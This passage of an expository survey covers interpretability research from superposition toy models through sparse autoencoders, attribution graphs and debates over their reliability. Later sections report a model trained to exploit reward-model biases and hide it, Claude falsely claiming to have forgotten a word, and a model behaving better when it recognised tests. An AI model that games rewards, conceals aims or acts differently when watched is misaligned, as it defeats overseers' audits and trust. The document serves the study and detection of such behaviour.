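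The team generated synthetic data in which each feature was zero with probability *S*, its sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Each feature also had an importance, which weighted its reconstruction error in the loss. The team varied the sparsity, the importance and the numbers of features and dimensions, and trained a version of the model without the ReLU for comparison.

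With five features and two dimensions, what the network learned depended on how sparse the features were. When every feature was always active, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it kept four features, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. The version without the ReLU never kept more features than it had dimensions, no matter how sparse the data was.

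A pair of opposite directions is the easiest case to check by hand. Suppose a layer with a single dimension stores one feature as +1 and another as −1. If only the first is active, with a value of 0.6, the layer holds 0.6. The network recovers the first feature as 0.6 and the second as −0.6, which the ReLU turns into zero, so both values are correct. The network makes an error only when both features are active, because their values then offset each other.

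The error from sharing a dimension depends on how often both features are active at once. Suppose two equally important features are each active with probability *p*, independently of each other, in a model with no biases. Dropping the second feature gives an average squared error of *p*/3, while storing both gives *p*²/3. Sharing the dimension therefore cuts the error by a factor of ten when each feature is active a tenth of the time, but doesn't reduce it when both are always active.

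Larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, *m*, even though only *m* directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another. When Elhage and colleagues gave 400 equally important features to a layer with 30 dimensions, the features formed regular shapes such as triangles and tetrahedra. They suspected that some of this geometry was specific to their toy model. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a later analysis of the same model, distinguishes a partial phase, in which features overlap and the network still leaves some out, from a full phase, in which it represents them all.

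The experiment showed that a network can learn superposition if its data are sparse. Elhage and colleagues had made the data sparse themselves, and they thought it "very unclear" what would carry over to real networks. They also assumed that features are directions, and they struggled to define a feature. Their working definition, which they admitted was slightly circular, was a property of the input that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron.

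### Three directions in a plane

A slightly larger example shows what someone reading such a layer can and can't recover. Give three features directions of length 1 in a plane, 120° apart:

- *d₁* = (1, 0)
- *d₂* = (−0.5, 0.87)
- *d₃* = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product measures how far an activation extends along a direction, and is calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others. The table uses the same three directions to store the features and to read them back, with no biases, and replaces negative dot products with zero.

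| True feature values | Activation | Dot products | Recovered values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 0) | (−1, 1.73) | (−1, 2, −1) | (0, 2, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

One active feature comes back exactly, because the ReLU removes its negative interference with the other two. Two active features come back at half strength, because each subtracts half of its value from the other. Doubling every result would correct that row, but a single feature of size 2 would then come back as 4. A slower method that searches for the smallest set of features adding up to (0.5, 0.87) would find the right answer. No method can recover the features in the last row, because three equal features leave exactly the same activation as no features.

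How well this works for storing three features depends on how often they occur together. If each is independently active on 5% of inputs, then among the inputs with anything active, about 95% have one feature, 5% have two and fewer than 0.1% have all three. If each is active on half of inputs, the shares are 43%, 43% and 14%. Recovery therefore relies on most features being absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues made the same point about the last row, that if features are equally important and sparse, the best combination for a network to lose is the one in which all of them are equally active.

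### The sparse autoencoder

The three directions in the plane are given, but in a language model researchers have only the activations and must work out both the directions and the values. Training a network without superposition would be simpler, and researchers at Anthropic tried it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that forcing very few neurons to fire at once eliminated superposition, but that the neurons still had several meanings.

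They explained this using a network with one neuron that is either on or off. Four equally likely features, A to D, each call for a different next token (a word or piece of a word). If the neuron fires only for A, the network can predict the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it fires for A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training to predict text therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. The team had made a modest attempt at transparency by design, and concluded that changing the architecture would not make every neuron in a language model readable.

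They turned instead to dictionary learning, which researchers had used since the 1990s to model how the brain encodes natural images. It takes a large set of data points and looks for a "dictionary" of directions such that each data point is roughly a sum of only a few of them. A sparse autoencoder is a cheap, approximate way to do this. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of the network they are studying, whose own weights stay fixed. The version below comes from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, with simplified notation:

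- Encoder: *fᵢ* = max(0, *eᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*)
- Decoder: *x̂* = *c* + the sum, over all latents, of *fᵢdᵢ*
- Loss: ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* × the sum, over all latents, of *fᵢ*‖*dᵢ*‖

The encoder takes a list of activations, *x*, and computes a number *fᵢ* for each of its units, called latents. It normally has many more latents than *x* has dimensions. The decoder rebuilds the activations by multiplying each latent's direction *dᵢ* by *fᵢ* and adding the results. The direction that detects a feature, *eᵢ*, can differ from the direction that rebuilds it, *dᵢ*, unlike in the plane. The numbers *bᵢ* and the list *c* are biases.

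The first part of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. If every *dᵢ* has length 1, the second part is *λ* times the sum of the latent activations. Without the factor ‖*dᵢ*‖, the length of the direction, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate. Training uses backpropagation to lower the average loss over many activations. The loss has no term for concepts or for what the larger network does next.

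The number *λ* sets how strongly training penalizes the use of latents. Raising it makes fewer latents fire on each input, which leaves a person less to examine but makes the reconstruction less accurate. At zero, training does not favor a readable set of directions over any other set that reconstructs the activations equally well.

The penalty also distorts the latents' values. Suppose one latent with a direction of length 1 accounts for the whole activation, its true value is 2 and *λ* is 0.4. Setting the latent to 2 gives no error and a penalty of 0.8. Setting it to 1.8 gives a squared error of 0.04 and a penalty of 0.72, for a total of 0.76, which is the lowest possible. In such a case the best value is *λ*/2 too low, and a feature with a true value below *λ*/2 disappears. Researchers call this shrinkage, and Templeton and colleagues believed it significantly harmed their results.

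Bricken and colleagues preferred the autoencoder to more powerful methods partly because it does only about as much computation as one of the network's own layers. A more thorough search, like the one that would correct the second row of the table, might recover features that the network itself cannot extract from its activations.

Other researchers soon changed parts of the recipe:

- Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a k-sparse autoencoder, which keeps only the *k* largest latent activations, so its designers choose the sparsity directly instead of through *λ*.
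- Rajamanoharan and colleagues added a gate to each latent to reduce shrinkage.
- Wright and Sharkey tackled shrinkage by fine-tuning the autoencoder after its main training.
- Braun and colleagues tried other measures of reconstruction than the squared error.
- Tamkin and colleagues used latents that are either on or off, with no values in between.

### Where the labels come from

When training ends, the latents have numbers and no names. People or language models supply the names afterwards.

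Reading the passages that activate each latent is too slow when there are thousands of latents, so researchers usually use a procedure that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023. A language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a description of it. The model then uses the description to predict how strongly the latent will fire on other passages. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the description did not help the model predict them.

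*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) gives the results for the first five latents in one of its dictionaries. The dictionary's order is arbitrary, so the researchers had not picked these five for their clarity.

| Description by GPT-4, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
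| The letter "W" and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5 and, less strongly, personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The second description is slightly worse than no description. The fourth has the highest score, even though the latent it describes has at least two meanings. A good score therefore shows that a description predicts a latent's activity, not that the latent has only one meaning.

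Sparse autoencoders more or less make researchers follow McDermott's advice about wishful names, because each latent starts with only a number and someone has to produce evidence before naming it. The name may still be wrong or too broad. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that fires almost entirely on apostrophes, but "apostrophes" is too broad a label because the latent doesn't fire on all of them. The dictionary has separate latents for the apostrophes in words like "we'll" and "don't".

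A label based on what activates a latent also doesn't show how the latent affects the network's predictions. Researchers test this by removing the latent and seeing how the predictions change. When Cunningham and colleagues removed the apostrophe latent, the main effect was that the model became less likely to predict an "s" next, as expected if it used the latent to write words like "let's".

### Small language models

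In December 2022, three months after *Toy Models of Superposition*, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published an interim report on sparse autoencoders. Cunningham and colleagues, who built on it, cite it as evidence that an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty can recover the features that generated a set of data. Researchers can test this directly only when they already know those features. They don't know them for language models, so the two teams that applied the method to language models in 2023 had to judge their results indirectly.

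Cunningham, Sharkey and colleagues studied two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose names give their size in millions of weights. They mostly took activations from the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. It has 512 dimensions in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger. They compared the scores of 150 latents with the scores of other directions, including random ones and those found by two standard statistical techniques, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. In the early layers, the latents scored far higher. By layer 4 they were about level with independent component analysis, and in the final layer they were hardly better than the alternatives. The team thought the autoencoders might work less well there, or that later features might be harder to describe from the text that activates them.

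They also tested whether the model used the latents. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a language model should continue with "Bob". They ran the larger model on sentences like this and on copies that replaced Bob with another name, such as Vanessa. They then transferred latent values from the second run into the first, a few latents at a time, and measured how close the predictions came to those of the second run. To get equally close, they needed fewer transfers and smaller changes than with principal components. A dictionary trained with no sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. But with a stronger penalty, even the closest predictions were further from the target, because the dictionary rebuilt the activations less accurately.

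Bricken and colleagues worked on an even simpler network, a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on activations from eight billion data points, and analysed one with 4,096 latents in most detail. Some latents stop firing during training, so the team periodically reset these "dead" latents to match activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. Even so, 168 of the 4,096 never fired on 100 million examples, and another 292 fired less than once in a million. The team excluded both groups, about 11% of the total, from their later ratings.

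One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. No single neuron responds so specifically to Arabic script. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic only a small part. When the team trained a second network from a different random starting point, its dictionary contained a latent whose activity had a 0.91 correlation with that of the first. The team chose features that a simple program could recognise in text, so these are the best cases.

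To judge ordinary latents, Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, rated a sample of latents and neurons for how well he could interpret them, without knowing which were which. The team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, which meant he could not guess what the typical neuron represented.

The readable latents could still have reflected patterns in the text rather than anything the network had learned from it. To test this, the team shuffled the network's weights and trained an autoencoder on the scrambled network. Many of the resulting latents responded to a single token, and the team could make little sense of the rest. This suggests that the trained network's readable latents came at least partly from its training. The team also found that changing a latent altered the network's output in the way its label suggested, even though the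 autoencoder had not been trained on that output.

The dictionary's coverage of the layer is less certain. When the team replaced the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the network kept 79% of the improvement in prediction the layer normally provides. With the largest dictionary, which had 131,072 latents, it kept 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warned against taking these figures at face value, because the remainder is probably a long tail of rarer features, and some of the latents they counted were not cleanly interpretable.

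### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

On 21 May 2024, Templeton and colleagues published results for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. They counted a latent as dead if it did not fire in a sample of ten million tokens.

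| Latents | Dead | Remaining latents | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

The last column is an example of what Anthropic calls feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one concept into several narrower ones. Larger dictionaries also contained latents for concepts absent from the smaller ones, including a group for earthquakes.

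The following month Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported training a k-sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents on the activations of GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. Their changes to the training method left few dead latents even in their largest autoencoder, which suggests that most of Anthropic's 22 million dead latents resulted from the training method rather than a shortage of features in Claude. They also found larger autoencoders generally did better on three new measures: whether they recovered features the researchers expected, whether people could explain when the latents fired, and whether each latent affected only a few of the model's outputs.

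Anthropic's best-known latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The team used a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate about 1,000 passages for how well they matched that description. It rated the passages with the strongest activations as an excellent match, while some with weaker activations were about other San Francisco landmarks. The latent was more active than any other on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in every language the team tried. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, though the team had trained the autoencoder only on text.

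The team then "clamped" the latent, holding it at ten times its highest normal value while the model wrote. Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. The label was based only on passages that activate the latent, but it correctly predicted what would happen in a conversation where the latent would normally be inactive. But such a high value may have effects that normal values do not.

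Setting a latent to zero is a gentler test. The team gave Claude the sentence "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and looked for the latents that did most to make it continue with "sad" rather than "happy". They found two, one that responds to people wanting to be alone and one that responds to sadness. Some of the most active latents responded only to the words "be" and "alone" and had much less effect, so judging latents by activity alone would have overstated their importance.

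The dictionaries were also far from complete. Claude could name every London borough, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often it appeared in the data. The team estimated that finding a latent for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion working latents. A concept without its own latent may still be represented in the reconstruction by several broader latents together. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding all the features in every layer would require much more computing than training Claude had, and that the field needed methods that used less. They also had no way to tell when they had found every feature.

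Several latents are relevant to concerns about an AI's intentions, including ones for secrecy, sudden betrayal and biding one's time. In one test, the team asked Claude to forget a word. A transformer can't do this on request, but Claude claimed that it had. A latent for internal conflict was active just before the answer. When the team clamped it at twice its maximum activation, Claude repeated the word and explained that it could not forget. Clamping a latent for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

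A supervisor who saw the conflict latent become active would have had a reason to doubt Claude's answer, but would not have learned why Claude gave it. Templeton and colleagues cautioned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. A model trained on many stories about traitors will probably have a latent for betrayal whatever its own aims are. In the ambulance graph, "Patient survives" is the goal because of its position, and a list of latents has no equivalent of that position. One question the team left for later work was which latents become active when people ask Claude about its goals and values.

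## How well recovered features have stood up to tests, 2023 to 2026

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) will produce a dictionary of latents even if the network being studied uses nothing like them. Bricken and colleagues' test on a scrambled network suggests that a dictionary does reflect something the network has learned, but the test doesn't show how much of the dictionary comes from the network and how much from the autoencoder's own training.

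### Training the same autoencoder twice

If latents are the network's own units, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random initial weights.

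Latents come in no particular order, so the researchers used an algorithm that finds the best overall pairing. They measured how well two latents match by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They paired the latents once by the directions that detect features and once by the directions that rebuild them, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. That threshold allows an angle of up to 46 degrees, which is still much closer than chance would usually produce, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

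The two autoencoders shared only 42% of their latents. A larger pair, with 131,000 latents each and trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia-160M. On average, about 35% of the latents in each of the nine had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 58% chance of going unmatched in each comparison, only about 1% would have gone unmatched in all eight. So some latents recur across runs, while others depend on the starting point.

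Many of the unmatched latents are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for picking out the right passages. Its closest match in the other autoencoder responded to stray characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second autoencoder would not have known about the first latent.

The result depends partly on how the autoencoder is designed and trained. The k-sparse design was less stable than the older one with a sparsity penalty, and earlier studies of smaller autoencoders of the older type had found more than 90% of latents in common. Longer training increased the overlap, but adding latents reduced it. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be treated as a complete list of the features the network uses.

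Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more hopeful. They suppose that a network builds each activation from a few members of a large, fixed set of "atomic" features. Under certain conditions, they prove, a dictionary too small to hold all the atoms will still recover the most common ones. If a dictionary has *m* latents, the theorem guarantees an atom a place when:

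- frequency of the atom ≥ *C* × the combined frequency of all atoms ranked below the *m* most common

Here *C* is a constant that does not depend on the size of the dictionary. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows with the square root of *m*, so guaranteeing twice as many takes four times as many latents. In simulations, dictionaries recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

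The theory predicts that latents in a small dictionary will reappear in larger ones. To test this, Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger sizes at the same 0.7 threshold. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, the figure was usually zero and never above 15%.

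Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement between smaller dictionaries. Barez and colleagues report that frequent features with a clear meaning tend to be stable, while rare ones vary a lot from run to run. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a dictionary to find a rare sign of danger. Peng and colleagues tested only embedding models, so their 70% figure may not carry over to a model that writes text.

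### Splitting and absorption

The sparsity penalty can distort even a stable latent, through what researchers call feature absorption. Barez and colleagues describe a latent that activates on words starting with S but not on "short", because a more specific latent for "short" has absorbed part of the first latent's direction.

Training encourages it because one merged latent can incur a smaller penalty than two separate ones. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" and "the word short" by two perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for "short" is their sum. With one latent for each direction, the autoencoder rebuilds the activation exactly when both latents have a value of 1, for a penalty of 2*λ*. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions also rebuilds it exactly, with a value of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41*λ*. The general "starts with S" latent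 then stays inactive on "short", so a person who uses it to detect words starting with S will miss that word.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, extends this reasoning to dictionaries with unlimited latents. The lengths of several vectors add up to at least the length of their sum, so the penalty for an exact reconstruction can't be less than *λ* times the length of the activation. An autoencoder reaches that minimum if it has a latent pointing exactly along every activation. The penalty is therefore lowest when each direction that occurs in the data has its own latent, and such a dictionary would be useless as an explanation. Dorrell also concludes that when a broad feature splits into narrow ones in a larger dictionary, the split is no evidence that the network lacks the broad one, because the method would produce it either way.

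Peng and colleagues found that a broad feature can weaken as dictionaries grow and then recover as they grow further. In their dictionary with 512 latents, one latent caught at least 88% of the inputs in each of four groups, those beginning with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 latents, "ab", "ap" and "as" had their own latents, and the general latent for "a" caught only 24%, 34% and 39% of those groups. In much larger dictionaries, a good general latent appeared again. The dip in the general latent's coverage disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use as many latents per input as the largest ones.

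Dorrell and Peng's team can both be right, because they studied different training objectives. Merging two latents that fire together always lowers the penalty Dorrell analysed. Peng and colleagues used k-sparse autoencoders, which can use up to a fixed number of latents on each input without penalty, so merging helps only if the freed slot is needed for another latent. Whether a dictionary contains "starts with S" therefore depends partly on how its makers enforced sparsity.

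### Features that researchers planted

With synthetic data, researchers can check directly whether an autoencoder finds the right features, because they chose those features themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the features in such data. In the conference version, three of four leading designs recovered between 7% and 9% of the features but explained about 71% of the variance, so an autoencoder can evidently reconstruct most of an activation from the wrong features.

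Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, had even less success. He planted 256 features in a 64-dimensional space, with an average of at most about eight active at a time, and trained 200 autoencoders to find them. Across all the runs, only 215 of 51,200 possible matches reached his threshold of 0.95 cosine similarity, although the reconstructions were nearly perfect. But the experiment is weak evidence about newer designs, because these autoencoders used the plain sparsity penalty and in several settings were hardly sparse, with almost half of their latents active at once.

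Good reconstruction is a poor guide because different sets of latents can add up to the same activation. Take a dictionary with three directions in a plane:

- rain = (1, 0)
- darkness = (0, 1)
- storm = (0.71, 0.71)

The activation (2, 1) equals both 2 × rain + 1 × darkness and 1 × rain + 1.41 × storm. Both descriptions are exact and use two latents, so nothing in a k-sparse autoencoder that allows two latents favors either one. An observer would report that the network had represented darkness or a storm, depending on which description they used.

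Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that this can happen even if every training run produces the same dictionary. They also give a condition that nearly rules it out. Write *z* for a list of latent values and *Dz* for the activation those values rebuild. For every *z* built from the latents that two observed inputs use between them, the dictionary must roughly preserve length:

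- (1 − *δ*)‖*z*‖² ≤ ‖*Dz*‖² ≤ (1 + *δ*)‖*z*‖²

The smaller *δ* is, the closer the values are to being unique. The weather dictionary fails this condition badly, because subtracting one description of (2, 1) from the other gives 1 × darkness − 1.41 × storm + 1 × rain. Those values have a squared length of 4 but rebuild an activation of exactly zero. Nelson and colleagues changed the k-sparse design so that its dictionaries approximately meet the condition, and both its stability and its reconstructions improved. They point out that agreement between runs is only a first requirement, since two autoencoders could agree and still miss the features the network uses.

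Reconstruction also loses information. When Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt by their largest autoencoder, its predictions were only about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The missing information may include rare features, or structure that a sum of a few directions can't capture. Dictionaries also fit some text better than other text. Dorrell derived conditions that an ideal dictionary must meet, and found that real dictionaries met them on their training data but failed more often the less similar the data was to it.

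### Detecting and steering

An engineer might not mind whether latents are the network's own units as long as they work well for a task such as detection. The usual alternative is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags the input if the total passes a threshold. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples. An SAE-based detector works the same way but takes latents as its input.

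In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, described using SAEs and linear probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, with a focus on prompts unlike the training examples. The linear probes did better and took little compute. SAEs ought to have had the advantage on unfamiliar prompts, since a latent that really represented harmful intent should respond however the user phrased the request, while a probe might have learned some quirk of its examples. Because of this result and similar work, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority "for the moment".

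An autoencoder calculates its latents from the activations, so it can't add information that the probe lacks, and it usually loses some. Its advantage would have to come from presenting the information in a more convenient form. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for that advantage where ordinary probes should struggle:

- few training examples
- far more examples of one class than of the other
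- wrong labels
- test data that differs from the training data

Averaged over many datasets, logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear probe, performed best in all four conditions. SAEs also seemed to help with finding misleading patterns and poor-quality data, but the researchers then matched those results with simpler methods. They wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that this kept happening, and that they had "really wanted SAEs to win". Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both the probing paper and the Google DeepMind post, so the two results are not fully independent.

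The AxBench benchmark (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering as well as detection on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. The best detector used a simple method. It takes the average activation on text that contains a concept, subtracts the average on text that doesn't, and uses the difference as a direction. For steering, no method beat asking the model in the prompt to bring in the concept. SAEs were not competitive at either task. Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge latent had been a striking demonstration, but a prompt could also make a model talk about the bridge.

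In *Position*, a paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, Peng, Movva and colleagues reply that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task. To train a probe or write a prompt, a person must already know which concept to look for. An SAE needs no labels, so it can find concepts nobody had thought of. They accept that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts, but recommend them for discovering unknown ones, both in auditing AI systems and in the social and health sciences.

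This argument fits the evidence well. Someone who finds an unexpected latent can collect labelled examples, train a probe and check whether the concept is real, so it matters less that another autoencoder might have missed it. The argument is weaker when a search finds nothing. If two runs can differ in more than half of their latents, finding nothing in one run is poor evidence that there was nothing to find.

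### The hidden-objective audit

Anthropic ran the most direct test of whether anyone can discover an unknown aim in a language model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to seek high scores from its reward model, the program that scores a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing supposed biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and not to disclose that it was doing so. The model also exploited other biases that had appeared only in the documents, which suggests it had learned something more general than a set of habits.

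Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. The three teams that had its weights and training data all identified the hidden objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model and didn't find the objective.

The successful teams used several methods, including SAEs, searches of the training data and attempts to trick the model into revealing itself. An SAE can connect an odd answer with its source. An investigator who notices chocolate in an unlikely recipe can look up which latents were active at that point. If the same latents respond strongly to documents about the biases of reward models, the chocolate probably comes from what the model learned about those biases.

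The audit is the best evidence so far that people can find an aim they were not told about. How much the SAEs contributed is less clear, because every team that could look inside the model could also search its training data, which contained documents describing the biases in plain English. If a model picked up an aim by accident, its training data would contain no such documents. The researchers had also planted this aim recently and on purpose, so it may have been unusually distinct.

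### Tracing one answer at a time

An SAE's latents show what a network represents at one point, but not how it gets from one step to the next. In March 2025 Anthropic published two studies of a method for tracing these steps. The method uses a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the output of part of a layer from its input, so its latents describe a calculation instead of a state. In Anthropic's version, a latent in one layer can contribute directly to every later layer.

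The researchers use these latents to build a replacement for the original model. Barez and colleagues note that for a small 18-layer model, the replacement by itself agreed with the original on the most likely next token for only about half of the prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore copy the original model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, and correct for the latents' errors. The replacement then matches the original exactly on that prompt.

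With those parts fixed, the effect of one latent on another is a multiplication. Suppose a latent for "Texas" has a value of 2, and the direction it writes has a dot product of 0.4 with the direction that a latent for "Austin" reads. The Texas latent then adds 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 to the Austin latent's input. An attribution graph is a drawing of the largest of these effects. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas latents with ones for California, the model output "Sacramento".

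An attribution graph looks a lot like the ambulance graph, and a person can again predict what an edit will do. But an attribution graph covers only one prompt, while the ambulance graph covers every call the dispatcher will receive. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published were successes.

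One of those examples shows that a model's explanation of how it works can be wrong. Claude added 36 and 59 by two routes at once, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other working out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of carrying the one.

The team also applied the method to the model with the hidden objective. Latents for the biases of reward models were active at the start of the assistant's turn, even when the conversation had nothing to do with those biases, as if the objective had become part of the character the model was playing. Of the results described here, this comes closest to finding a goal by its position in a network. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and nobody has shown that the approach would reveal an objective that no one had planted.

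Even a careful explanation of a small network may later prove incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe how one team explained in 2023 how certain networks carry out group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. In 2024 a second team argued that this explanation was incomplete and offered another. In 2025 a third team found both incomplete and proposed a broader one.

### The pragmatic turn

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking. Wiblin's introduction reports that the most ambitious version of the field Nanda once hoped for is "probably dead". In December Nanda's team announced, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that over the past year it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would work directly on problems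 that matter for making AGI go well, and judge its progress by proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for those problems. The hidden-objective audit is one such task.

The post also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model, training a probe or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing something new only when these fail. This is a sensible response to the comparisons in which SAEs did worse than other methods. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presented the change as a way to work on safety problems in today's models.

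Critics thought the team was giving up too much. One commenter on the post argued that people can almost never predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Darwin having to predict how the theory of evolution would change the world before he had thought of it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that work aimed at understanding has to compete on score with methods that don't try to explain anything, so only work that scores well survives.

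The disagreement depends on what people need interpretability for. A probe that works is enough to catch a known kind of misbehaviour, and it would be odd to prefer a worse detector because it came with a theory. Probes are not enough to show that a model has no dangerous goal of any kind, because there is no list of everything to probe for. Nanda's team doubts that anyone can show this, so its choice is reasonable even for people who would prefer full understanding.

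### Activations described in words

Some researchers have stopped using dictionaries and instead ask a language model to describe activations directly. LatentQA trains a model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. A user could ask, for example, what the second model is planning, without first sorting through millions of latents.

The answers are hard to check. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the describing model may make something up. The "poor man's flight recorder" that Yudkowsky proposed in 2001, which would summarise an AI's thoughts in readable form, had the same weakness. With a latent, a person can at least read the passages that activate it.

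Developers have begun to use internal evidence before they release a model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the testing report published with the model in September 2025, describes a search for latents that had become more active during the later stages of training. Some of them represented fake or suspicious content, which suggested that the model could often recognise when it was being tested. When the researchers suppressed these latents, the model sometimes behaved somewhat worse. Its good behaviour in tests had therefore depended in part on recognising them as tests, which its answers alone might not have revealed. This fits the view that SAEs are more useful for identifying possible problems than for confirming or ruling them out.

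### Amodei's target for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei said he wanted something like a brain scan for finished models, which would give developers a good chance of finding tendencies to lie or seek power and flaws in reasoning. He would bet on the field getting there within five to ten years. Anthropic was aiming for an earlier date, with interpretability able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He worried that very powerful AI might arrive first, perhaps as early as 2026 or 2027.

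By late 2026 researchers could find millions of readable latents, trace the main steps behind some answers, and sometimes find an objective that colleagues had hidden in a model. These abilities fall short of reliably detecting most problems. To measure reliability, researchers would need to test the tools on many models with known faults and count how many they missed. Barez and colleagues consider the lack of agreed tests of this sort one of the field's most pressing problems. The computing power required is another obstacle, since training the transcoders for a model with nine billion weights can take thousands of hours on specialised chips, and the leading models are far larger.

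Barez and colleagues say it is still largely untested whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They recommend using interpretability as one safeguard among several and wording its results narrowly. For example, investigators who have traced only the strongest tenth of a network's connections should report that they found no mechanism for deception among those connections, not that the model has none.

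## Why early theorists did not foresee the reading of trained networks

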